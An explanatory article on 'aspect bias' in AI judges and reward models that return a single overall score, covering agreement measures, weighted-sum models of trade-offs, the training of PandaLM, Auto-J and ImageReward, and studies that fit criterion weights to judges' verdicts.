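# Aspect bias in evaluators that give a single overall score

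## What is aspect bias in an overall score?

Aspect bias is a fault that critics find in automatic evaluators, which are programs that grade AI-generated text or images in place of a person. Many of these programs give a single verdict or number for overall quality. An answer can be accurate but hard to follow, so an overall score has to give some weight to each aspect of quality, such as accuracy and clarity. The score has aspect bias when nobody has stated those weights and they differ from the ones its user has in mind.

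Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) write in *UFEval* that overall-score evaluators, which they call "coarse-grained", cannot identify a model's specific weaknesses and often introduce aspect bias. Their examples include PandaLM, Auto-J and ImageReward.

### Why AI output needs judges

Much of what people ask of AI systems can't be marked against an answer key, as a multiple-choice test can. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey by Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), gives the example of summarizing a news story. A good summary captures the key information, stays faithful to the story and reads coherently and fluently, but no single summary is the correct one. Older automatic measures such as BLEU counted the short runs of words that an output shared with a reference text, so they gave lower scores to good answers that used different words. Human graders remain the gold standard, but they are slow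 and expensive, so developers want a machine to do the job.

One such machine is the AI judge, a language model (sometimes one that also handles images) that has been prompted or further trained to evaluate outputs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test of this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended, two-part questions, and compared its verdicts with those of human experts.

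The other common machine is the reward model, which learns from people's preferences to give any output a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that produces a single number. They feed it pairs of answers, in each of which an annotator has preferred one, and adjust it until the preferred answers get the higher numbers. The recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

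P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if their scores differ by one, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance. Developers then use the scores to rank outputs or to train other models. The annotator never has to give a reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using, and that the Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values really are one number.

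Evaluators also differ in how many outputs they judge at once. A pairwise evaluator picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie, while a pointwise evaluator scores one output alone. Reward models are pointwise, and *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that in a comparison the output with the higher score wins. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. They add that pointwise scores can miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

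A criterion is one named quality on which an evaluator judges an output, such as accuracy or clarity. Papers also call it an "attribute", "dimension" or "aspect", and the last of these gives the bias its name. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a description of what earns each score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, has a short rubric with four criteria: correctness of the result, legal knowledge, clarity, and subsumption, the legal term for fitting the facts under the rule.

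An evaluation prompt can list several criteria but require only one overall judgment. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to return one integer. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then requires the judge to pick a winner. It gives no weights, so the judge has to decide how much extra depth makes up for lower accuracy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single metric, and say that a fuller evaluation would separate them.

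A judge can instead return a verdict on each criterion, either considering the criteria one at a time or reading the whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time as its main method to avoid the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression influences its score on every criterion.

### How researchers measure agreement with people

Researchers usually rate a judge by its agreement with people, which they measure in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of comparisons in which the judge and a person give the same verdict, called accuracy, agreement or exact match. The result depends heavily on whether ties are counted. On the first part of the MT-Bench questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts 66% of the time with ties and 85% without them. Human experts matched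 each other 63% and 81% of the time, and random verdicts would match 33% and 50% of the time. So GPT-4 agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, whether or not ties were counted. But the well-known figure of "over 80%" leaves out ties, which removed more than a third of the votes.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

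The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, handles more than two raters and graded scales.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026, and found κ far below raw agreement on MT-Bench for every one. The best by κ, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 0.849 and a κ of 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only part of this gap. With their chance baseline of about one third, raw agreement of 0.849 would give a κ of 0.77. A κ of 0.511 would require raw agreement of about 0.67, close to what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. Norman and colleagues exclude ties from raw agreement but apparently include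 them in κ, which seems to explain much of the gap. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites one study with a smaller gap, where raw agreement was 0.80 and κ was 0.59 on the same data.

When one label dominates, κ can be near zero even though raters agree on most answers. If two raters each flag five answers in a hundred as harmful, but never the same five, they agree on 90 answers. Two raters who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5 on average, so κ is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, reports κ values around zero for very rare kinds of violation, despite high raw agreement. Whether this is a defect of κ is debatable, since the two raters in the example never agree that an answer is harmful.

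For scores and league tables, researchers use rank correlation, which compares orderings. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Five systems make ten pairs, so a judge that reverses one pair gets (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Spearman's coefficient compares the ranks directly. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, uses both, along with the share of model pairs that land in the same order. Ties are a problem here too. *Ties Matter* (2023) constructs a case in which one metric gets one of fifteen pairs wrong and another gets six wrong, yet existing versions of tau give the better metric about the same score or even a lower one, because they give no credit for a correctly predicted tie.

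Correlation also doesn't measure whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a hypothetical judge that consistently scores 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.95, but its κ is only 0.45.

All of these measures compare one verdict with another, without taking into account the reasons behind them. A judge can therefore do well on every measure while basing its verdicts on criteria that its user cares little about.

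### A weighted sum

The simplest model of an overall judgement multiplies each criterion score by a weight and adds up the results:

overall score = sum of (weight × criterion score)

A weight is how much a difference on one criterion moves the overall judgement, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose response A scores 4 on accuracy and 2 on clarity, while response B scores 2 on accuracy and 5 on clarity. Let w be the weight on accuracy, so the weight on clarity is 1 − w. Then A's overall score is 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w, and B's is 2w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 3w.

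| Weight on accuracy (w) | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 | B |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | B |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | tie |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | A |

The verdict flips at w = 0.6. Nobody has changed their mind about how accurate or how clear either response is.

The linear model is a simplification. A real judge may give a low overall score because of one bad factual error, even if the prose is very good, and it might not compute separate scores.

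In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the same model to two replies to someone who asks how to get to campus. One reply names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. The rubric has a pass-or-fail criterion for each of these four features, so each reply passes two and fails two. If the criteria that favour the longer reply have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the longer reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, so the rubric doesn't determine which reply is better. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for when a judge names a winner anyway without declaring the trade-off it needed to do so.

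Their remedy is to compute one response's lead over the other under every weighting the rubric allows, and to name a winner only if the same response always leads. In the accuracy and clarity example, A's lead is 5w − 3, where w is the weight on accuracy. A rubric without weights allows any w from 0 to 1, so the lead runs from −3 to +2 and there is no winner. If the rubric requires accuracy to have a weight of at least 0.7, the lead runs from +0.5 to +2, so A wins without anyone having to fix the exact weight.

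### Biased for whom?

A judgement can be biased only relative to the weighting it should have used, and someone has to choose that weighting. Suppose a judge behaves as though w were 0.5 and picks B. That verdict is right for a teacher who wants explanations for beginners and cares equally about accuracy and clarity. A hospital that publishes advice on drug doses might put 0.8 on accuracy, in which case A should have won comfortably. The judge's verdict is therefore biased relative to the hospital's weighting but not the teacher's.

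A judge and a user can weight criteria differently and still reach the same verdict. Suppose the judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.7, the user gives it 0.9, and both give the rest to clarity. They disagree only on pairs where the preferred response changes at a weight between 0.7 and 0.9. For example, if one response scores 4 on accuracy and 1 on clarity, and another scores 3 and 4, the preference changes at 0.75, so the judge prefers the second response and the user prefers the first. If one response is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, it wins under any weighting that gives every criterion some weight. On a test set made up of such pairs, a judge with almost any weights would show excellent agreement with people.

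An experiment by Pan and colleagues supports this. They gave six openly available models 4,200 pairs of responses, stated exactly which response was ahead on each of five criteria, and told the models to name a winner only if one response was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. All six models judged all 2,566 clear cases correctly. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they broke the rule and named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. These were fairly small models running without step-by-step reasoning. In a related test, three models that did reason broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. That is a large improvement, but it is an improvement in following an explicit rule, and most judging prompts contain no rule about trade-offs.

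A judge and its user can also disagree because they score the criteria differently, even if they weight them the same way. Pan and colleagues took human ratings from a dataset called MultiPref and used a fixed rule to derive verdicts from each rater's own criterion scores. The verdicts contradicted that rater's overall preference 0.6% of the time. When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%, with the same rule and the same 2,707 comparisons. Showing aspect bias therefore requires holding the criterion scores fixed and finding that the weights still differ.

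### Three complaints that travel together

Complaints about overall scores tend to arrive in a bundle, and it helps to take the bundle apart.

Some critics object that the weights are unstated. An evaluator's makers could answer this objection by publishing the weights, without changing any scores. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested AI judges on marketing ideas, similarly recommends that developers state what the judge is for, disclose its criteria and publish a score for each. But a prompted judge or a reward model usually has no list of weights to publish. Someone has to estimate them from its verdicts, and a single verdict reveals very little. If a judge prefers B to A in the example above, we learn only that its w is below 0.6.

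Another objection is that the weights are wrong for the purpose, which publishing them does not fix. A judge with published equal weights is still the wrong one for the hospital. If a judge's weights were undisclosed but happened to put 0.8 on accuracy, it would serve the hospital well until something changed. Aspect bias in the strict sense requires weights that are both undisclosed and wrong for the purpose.

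Another objection is that an overall score cannot locate a weakness, even if the weights are public and exactly right. With equal weights, a system that scores 5 on accuracy and 2 on clarity gets 3.5, and so does a system that scores 2 on accuracy and 5 on clarity. The first needs clearer prose and the second needs more accurate facts, but their developers can't tell this from the overall score. If an update turned one system into the other, the score would not change. Strictly, this is a loss of information rather than a bias, and any rule that turns two scores into one will lose some.

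An AI judge often explains its verdict, which Zheng and colleagues count among its advantages, but the explanation can be flawed even when the verdict is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' written critiques with people's, using another AI model to do the matching, and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. In one example, a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, found both factually correct, and preferred the better-structured one. The human critic preferred the same answer, but because the other one contained historical errors. Any measure of agreement would count this as a success, but a developer who followed the judge's critique would have improved the losing answer's structure and left its errors in place.

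## How do PandaLM, Auto-J and ImageReward reach an overall judgement?

The three systems that Hong and colleagues name all date from 2023. PandaLM and Auto-J judge text, and ImageReward judges pictures. Each system's researchers drew up criteria and used them to collect training data, but the finished evaluator doesn't receive those criteria as input or return a score for each one.

### PandaLM

Developers who fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular job) need to compare the answers of many versions to find good settings, such as how fast the model learns. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a judge to make these comparisons. It reads an instruction and two responses, then writes "1", "2" or "Tie", followed by a short reason and a reference answer of its own.

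PandaLM's training instructions came from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000. Wang and colleagues collected answers from five language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compare the answers in pairs. They discarded every pair for which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. That left 300,000 examples, with verdicts from GPT-3.5 rather than people.

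Wang and colleagues set the criteria in their prompts for GPT-3.5. Beyond correctness, they designed the prompts to cover relative conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness, formality and adherence to instructions, as well as logical fallacies, needless repetition, bad grammar and irrelevance. They report no weights for these criteria. Conciseness and comprehensiveness often conflict, so GPT-3.5 had to weigh them anew for each pair, and a verdict of "1" or "2" doesn't record how it weighed them.

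PandaLM's own training prompt contains instructions to evaluate two responses and write a reference answer, but no evaluation criteria. PandaLM starts out as LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and learns to predict, word by word, the verdict, reason and reference answer that GPT-3.5 wrote. If GPT-3.5 tended to favour longer answers, PandaLM would learn to favour them too, even though its prompt doesn't mention length.

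The written reasons can lack detail. In one training example, the task is to give an example of qualitative data. One response offers customer feedback and the other a customer review. The verdict is a tie, and the stated reason is that both responses are correct and similar. This doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 considered clarity or formality.

To test PandaLM, Wang and colleagues hired three annotators and trained them to attend to the same criteria. They dropped the pairs on which the annotators diverged most, which cut the test set from about 2,500 to 999. This helped produce very high agreement (κ of 0.85 to 0.88). PandaLM's 7-billion-parameter version matched the human verdict on 59.3% of pairs and its 70-billion-parameter version on 66.9%, compared with 63.0% for GPT-3.5 and 66.5% for GPT-4.

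Many of the smaller version's errors were ties. Wang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and recorded contradictory verdicts as a tie. PandaLM ended up with 297 ties, while people called 105. So at least 192 of its roughly 407 errors were ties on pairs where people saw a winner. Some of these ties may reflect sensitivity to the order of the responses rather than a judgement of their quality.

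### Auto-J

In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier judges, including PandaLM, for ignoring that different tasks call for different criteria. For their own judge, Auto-J, they defined 58 scenarios, grouped under headings such as summarization, code and creative writing, and wrote 332 criteria, each with a name and a description. Some criteria apply to many scenarios and others to just one.

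The training pairs came from public datasets in which people had chosen between two responses. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses again, with the criteria for the relevant scenario in its system message (the model's standing instructions). They kept only the 3,436 pairs for which GPT-4's verdict matched the human one.

The filter ensures that the verdicts in the training data match human choices, but the reasons come only from GPT-4. The people who made the original choices didn't use the 332 criteria. Suppose someone preferred a response because it was funny, and GPT-4 picked the same response because it was well organized. The pair would pass the filter, and Auto-J would learn to give organization as the reason.

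Auto-J also scores single responses. When GPT-4 was given the criteria, it stuck to them too closely. For each of 960 responses, Li and colleagues therefore had it write one critique with the criteria and one without, then merge the two and give a final rating. The critiques written with the criteria tended to be longer, while those written without them were more concise and could pick up details that the criteria didn't cover.

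Li and colleagues withheld the criteria from the trained judge, Auto-J. In early experiments they included the list of criteria in its input, but those models performed poorly and often just paraphrased the list. So they removed the list and still trained Auto-J to write critiques like GPT-4's, expecting it to learn the criteria from those examples. They liken this to context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it still had instructions that are no longer in its prompt. They think removing the list made Auto-J much more general. It also means that users who disagree with the criteria can't edit them in the input.

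Auto-J starts from a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and, like PandaLM, is trained to predict text. Given two responses, it compares them on several named criteria and then gives a decision. Given one response, it writes a critique followed by a rating. Neither format includes a score for each criterion, so nobody can recompute the overall judgement from its parts.

On a test set of 1,392 pairs, 24 from each scenario, Auto-J agreed with people 55.0% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, 42.7% for ChatGPT and 38.9% for PandaLM. These figures look low partly because a judge got credit only if it gave the same verdict in both orders and that verdict matched the human one. A judge that picked at random among the three possible verdicts each time would have scored about 11%. Auto-J's 55.0% is therefore not directly comparable with the 59.3% that PandaLM scored on its own test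 set.

### ImageReward

For a picture, the criteria include whether it shows what the user asked for and whether it looks right. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out to train a reward model for images that AI systems generate from text. They took real users' prompts, each with four to nine images, and hired annotators from a professional company to judge them. They ended up with 8,878 valid prompts and 136,892 pairs of images.

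The annotation was unusually detailed. For each image, the annotator gave three ratings from 1 to 7:

- overall quality
- text-image alignment, meaning how well the image matches the prompt
- fidelity, meaning whether things look as they should, so that a unicorn has one horn and Spider-Man has two legs

The annotator also ticked boxes for problems such as distorted bodies, blur, or sexual or violent content. The annotator then ranked all the images for that prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier scores.

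Xu and colleagues' annotation guidelines, published in the paper's appendix, explain how to trade one criterion against another. For most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness were to count for more than alignment. But an image that clearly matched the prompt better could win if it was only slightly worse on the other two criteria and avoided sensitive content. Where these rules didn't settle the choice, annotators were to use their best judgement. The guidelines give a rough order of priority but no numerical weights, so the complaint that nobody has stated the weights is weaker here than it is for PandaLM.

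But Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward only on the rankings. They used the alignment and fidelity ratings to describe the data and check the results. They found, for example, that distorted bodies were the most common problem, with an average frequency of 21% across types of prompt. ImageReward starts from BLIP, an existing model that handles images and text together, and outputs one number.

Training works on two images at a time. Let T be the prompt and f the number that ImageReward gives to an image. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

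loss = −log σ(f(T, better image) − f(T, worse image))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The σ term is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice, and the loss is minus its logarithm. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the better image is ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss rises to 2.13.

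To reduce the loss, training changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(1 − σ(gap)) × (slope of f for the better image − slope of f for the worse image)

The gap is the difference between the two scores, and the slope of f is how much the score would move if a parameter moved slightly. The annotator decides only which image is "better", and the rest of the expression comes from the model and the two images. Two annotators who chose the same image, one for its fidelity and the other for its alignment, would produce the same change.

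Suppose the model's score were a weighted sum of alignment and fidelity, with both weights starting at zero, and the preferred image led by 2 on fidelity and by 1 on alignment. The gap in scores would be zero, so 1 − σ(gap) would be 0.5. The update would then raise the weight on fidelity by 1 unit and the weight on alignment by 0.5 units, where the learning rate sets the size of the unit. This would happen even if the annotator cared only about alignment. If the preferred image also had brighter colours, and the model had a weight for brightness, that weight would rise too.

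Rankings can still help show what people value. Among thousands of pairs, some will differ in fidelity but not in alignment, and others the reverse. Together they can show roughly how much each criterion mattered to annotators on average. But if two criteria nearly always rise and fall together in the training images, the rankings can't show which one mattered. The model might put weight on the wrong one and still predict nearly every choice correctly, until someone used it on images that did well on one criterion and poorly on the other.

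ImageReward picked the image that people preferred in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The best older score that Xu and colleagues tested got 57.8%. On a separate set of 778 pairs, ImageReward agreed with annotators as often as they agreed with each other, 65.3% of the time. But Xu and colleagues drew the main test prompts from annotators who agreed most with the researchers, so the 65.1% measures agreement with a selected group.

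### Does the critique explain the verdict?

The term "coarse-grained" clearly fits ImageReward, which returns only a number. PandaLM and Auto-J also write comments on the responses, often mentioning particular criteria. If these comments reflect how the evaluator reached its verdict, they give a user much of what an overall score leaves out. Otherwise, they could mislead the user about why a response won.

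PandaLM writes its verdict before its reason. Each piece of text a language model produces depends only on what came before it, so the written reason can't have contributed to the verdict. The reason could still be accurate, because the same features of the responses might lead the model to both, but the format doesn't ensure this.

Training on written reasons could still improve the verdicts, and Wang and colleagues argue that it does. When they trained PandaLM on verdicts alone, without reasons or reference answers, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 47.3%. The lower figure is odd, though, because the second response won in 472 of the 999 test pairs, so a judge that answered "2" every time, with one pass per pair, would have scored about the same.

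Later work makes a failed training run look more likely. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers, which pick a label and write no text, on PandaLM's data. On PandaLM's test set, the two scored 70.9% and 72.3%, while the released PandaLM scored 69.0%, so a judge can evidently learn PandaLM's task without seeing written reasons. One of the classifiers used DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller than the language model behind the other. PandaLM's 69.0% is about ten points above Wang and colleagues' own figure, perhaps because the two papers treated contradictory verdicts differently.

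Auto-J is a harder case because it writes its critique first, so its decision could depend on the critique. Li and colleagues trained a version that outputs only the decision, and it agreed with people 55.0% of the time. They report 54.8% for the full Auto-J in this comparison, though their main results give 55.0%. An ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number, got 54.5% after they trained it on the same pairs. With 1,392 test pairs, these differences are well within sampling error.

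Li and colleagues' result shows that high agreement with people gives no reason to trust Auto-J's critique, since a judge without one agrees just as often. The critique may still influence Auto-J's decision, because two judges with the same rate of agreement can reach their verdicts in different ways and may be right about different pairs. Testing this would require altering the critique, for instance by reversing its comments on tone, and checking whether the decision changed.

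Auto-J's one clear advantage over the ordinary reward model was in scoring single responses, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.39 for the reward model's. But Auto-J had also trained on 960 ratings from GPT-4, while the reward model had trained only on pairs of responses, so the difference could come from those extra examples rather than from the critiques.

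The critiques that Li and colleagues print as successes are not very reassuring either. In one case, a user wants an email telling the family about flights for Thanksgiving. Auto-J compares two drafts on purpose, tone, body, personalization and information richness, and prefers the second on all five. The second draft includes a question about plans for meals and activities, which Auto-J counts in its favor under every criterion except tone. Auto-J also credits the second draft with including the arrival and departure dates, but both drafts include them, and the second only adds the days of the week.

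People preferred the second draft too, so the verdict counts as correct. But a developer couldn't tell from the critique whether the draft won on five criteria or because one good question counted four times. In another example, Auto-J criticizes a grilled salmon recipe for lacking specific cooking times, then quotes the recipe's times, 5–7 minutes on one side and 3–4 on the other, and calls them vague. Auto-J rates the recipe 5 without indicating how much this complaint lowered the rating.

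The label fits all three systems if it refers to the judgement they return. The text that PandaLM and Auto-J produce gives a developer some leads to check, but it isn't a breakdown of the verdict.

### Could fine-tuned judges evaluate one criterion?

A user who wants to know about a single criterion could ask the judge about only that one. Huang and colleagues tried this with four fine-tuned judges: PandaLM, Auto-J, a similar pairwise judge called JudgeLM, and Prometheus. Prometheus is the most interesting because its makers built it for fine-grained evaluation, using thousands of criteria and feedback from GPT-4.

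Huang and colleagues used three datasets: HaluEval, which tests factuality in question answering, summaries and dialogue; ToxicChat, which tests for toxic content; and SALAD-Bench, which tests safety. Auto-J and Prometheus scored single outputs from the first two, and Huang and colleagues searched for the cut-off that best turned those scores into yes-or-no answers. On SALAD-Bench, the pairwise judges picked the better of two responses. Huang and colleagues ran Auto-J and Prometheus with their original prompts and with prompts adapted to the criterion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

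| Test | Auto-J, adapted prompt | Auto-J, original prompt | Prometheus, adapted prompt | Prometheus, original prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality: question answering | 58.3 | 59.6 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 72.5 |
| Factuality: summaries | 53.1 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 72.0 |
| Factuality: dialogue | 63.1 | 64.5 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 84.5 |
| Toxicity | 87.4 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 94.5 |
| Safety | 86.9 | 71.8 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

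GPT-4 scored highest on every test and led by a wide margin on factuality. PandaLM was tested only on safety, where it scored 57.0%, not much better than chance. The toxicity figures make Auto-J look better than it is. On F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, Auto-J scored 52 and GPT-4 scored 83.

Prometheus did worse than Auto-J on every test used for both, even though it was trained on named criteria. On Prometheus's own test set, a larger version had reached a correlation of about 0.87 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues conclude that Prometheus failed to learn how fine-grained criteria relate to evaluation results. So a judge can do very well on the kind of criteria it was trained on and still be poor at judging a criterion that someone else names.

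Some of the Prometheus figures are hard to interpret, though. With only two possible answers, always giving the more common one is right at least 50% of the time, so a cut-off that maximized accuracy on the test data should never leave Prometheus at 44.5%. Perhaps Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximize F1, or chose it on other data. The figures are better evidence that Prometheus did badly than of exactly how badly it did.

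The adapted prompts made little difference in most cases, and slightly lowered accuracy on every factuality and toxicity test. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that both judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions. Another of their experiments supports this interpretation, because PandaLM and JudgeLM kept to their original format when told to write an explanation before giving a verdict.

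But Auto-J didn't ignore its instructions in the safety test, where its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 86.9% when the prompt asked about safety. Huang and colleagues say that performance stayed roughly the same, which is wrong for this dataset. Auto-J compared pairs of responses here and scored single responses elsewhere, so it may respond to a named criterion only when comparing pairs, but one dataset isn't enough to tell.

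An evaluator can also judge a named criterion poorly without having aspect bias, since a small model that gives factual accuracy full weight may still miss a false statement. Comparing results between prompts is more informative than looking at the raw scores, because it at least shows whether asking for a criterion changes the results.

The same difficulty affects Huang and colleagues' results on LLMBar, a test set in which some pairs set a correct answer against an incorrect one that looks better, perhaps because it is more fluent or longer. Across four sets of such pairs, PandaLM chose the correct answer 17–43% of the time, Auto-J 21–47% and GPT-4 64–77%. Random guessing would get 50%. Both fine-tuned judges were clearly swayed by appearance. They may have noticed the errors but given them too little weight, which would be aspect bias for any user who cares about correctness, or they may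 have missed the errors and had only appearance to judge by.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on one task with one fixed prompt turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". As evidence, they trained three models on JudgeLM's data: one that writes out its judgements, one classifier of the same size and one much smaller classifier. The three models' predictions resembled one another much more than they resembled GPT-4's. The shared training data seems to have mattered more than whether a model could write out its judgements.

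### What came after them

Huang and colleagues proposed keeping fine-tuned judges for the half of cases where they were most confident and sending the rest to GPT-4. This raised Auto-J's average accuracy across four test sets from 69.1% to 77.2%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use only general-purpose models as judges, with the task and often the criteria written into the prompt.

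The specialized judge has a smaller role in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well AI judges evaluate systems that use software tools. The benchmark compares six language models as judges. It includes Prometheus-2, the successor to Prometheus, only as a baseline and leaves it out of the main statistics.

Criteria have also become more specific to each case. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests how models behave in difficult situations, gives each scenario its own pass and fail criteria. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour by AI agents, has OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge each response with a misalignment rubric tailored to the scenario and a reasoning rubric that is the same throughout. Auto-J's makers also wrote criteria for 58 scenarios, but the judges in the two 2026 papers are given the criteria when they judge.

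That doesn't make the judgements reliable. A human expert who checked GPT-5 mini's judgements on *AM-Bench* found that it often misclassified neutral phrases as malicious and sometimes treated a factual summary as a justification. A visible rubric at least lets a reader see which criterion the judge misapplied.

Some recent evaluations still use an overall judgement. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) lists seven criteria in its judging prompt, but counts a response as a success if it is at least as good as a reference answer and as a failure otherwise. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, uses four general-purpose models as judges without fine-tuning, and tries both minimal and detailed instructions. Each judge returns a label, "aligned" or "misaligned", and one rating from 1 to 9.

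## Which criteria decide an AI judge's overall verdict?

Listing criteria in a judge's prompt does not specify how much each one counts, and a single verdict gives little evidence of their weights. Researchers therefore study thousands of verdicts. Some fit weights that relate a judge's overall verdicts to its own judgements on each criterion. Others change one feature of the input at a time and measure how much the verdict changes.

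### Fitting weights to verdicts

Suppose a judge has compared responses A and B on several criteria, and has also named an overall winner. For each criterion, let d be +1 if the judge found more of it in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it found no clear difference. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the overall winners:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

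Here σ is the function from ImageReward's loss, which turns any number into a probability, and b is the judge's lean towards A when the criteria favour neither option. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *JudgeProfile* to study 21 AI judges.

These weights don't have to add up to 1, and they can be negative. A judge that marks down harmful responses has a negative weight on harmfulness. Suppose clarity has a weight of 0.5, b is zero, and A and B are equal on every other criterion. The judge then picks A 62% of the time if A is clearer, and 38% of the time if B is clearer. With a weight of 2, those figures would be 88% and 12%.

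As with ImageReward's rankings, it is hard to separate the effects of correlated criteria. If the more detailed response is also the more complete one in every pair, only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. Weights of 0.6 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0.3 and 0.3, or 2 and −1.4. If the two criteria favor different responses in only a handful of pairs, those pairs determine how the sum is divided between the weights, and a slightly different sample could give very different weights.

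Cao and colleagues use a common remedy, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that sum is 0.36 for weights of 0.6 and 0, and 0.18 for 0.3 and 0.3, so the regression returns the even split. This makes the answer more stable, but the even split comes from the penalty, and the judge's verdict might depend only on detail.

The weights also describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation, as Cao and colleagues point out. In their study, each judge picked the overall winner in one call and compared the responses on each criterion in separate calls, so it couldn't see its criterion judgements when it picked the winner. Suppose a judge always picks the longer response, and length isn't on the list of criteria. If longer responses are usually more complete, completeness will get a large weight even though the judge ignores it when picking the winner.

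### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment can avoid correlated criteria by varying them independently. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this with a model that rates freelance candidates. They built 10,800 profiles of imaginary web developers by combining different skills, experience, daily rates, reputations, work preferences, past employers, degrees and first names. They paired every profile with 16 project briefs and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chance of hiring from 0 to 10. The prompt listed no criteria.

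In a design like this, every value of one feature appears equally often with every value of the others. The effect of a degree is then just the average score of profiles with a master's minus the average score of those with a bachelor's, because the two groups are otherwise the same. Among real applicants, people with a master's might also differ in experience or pay. (The values that Hoffmann and colleagues list would give 21,600 combinations if they had crossed them all, so they may have tied two of the features together.)

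| Change from a well-matched candidate | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Less relevant technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Female European name | +0.002 (not significant) |
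| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

A weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.90). A random forest, which can also capture thresholds and interactions, explained 93%. So in this setting the AI judge behaved very much as if it were adding up weighted features, although nobody had given it weights.

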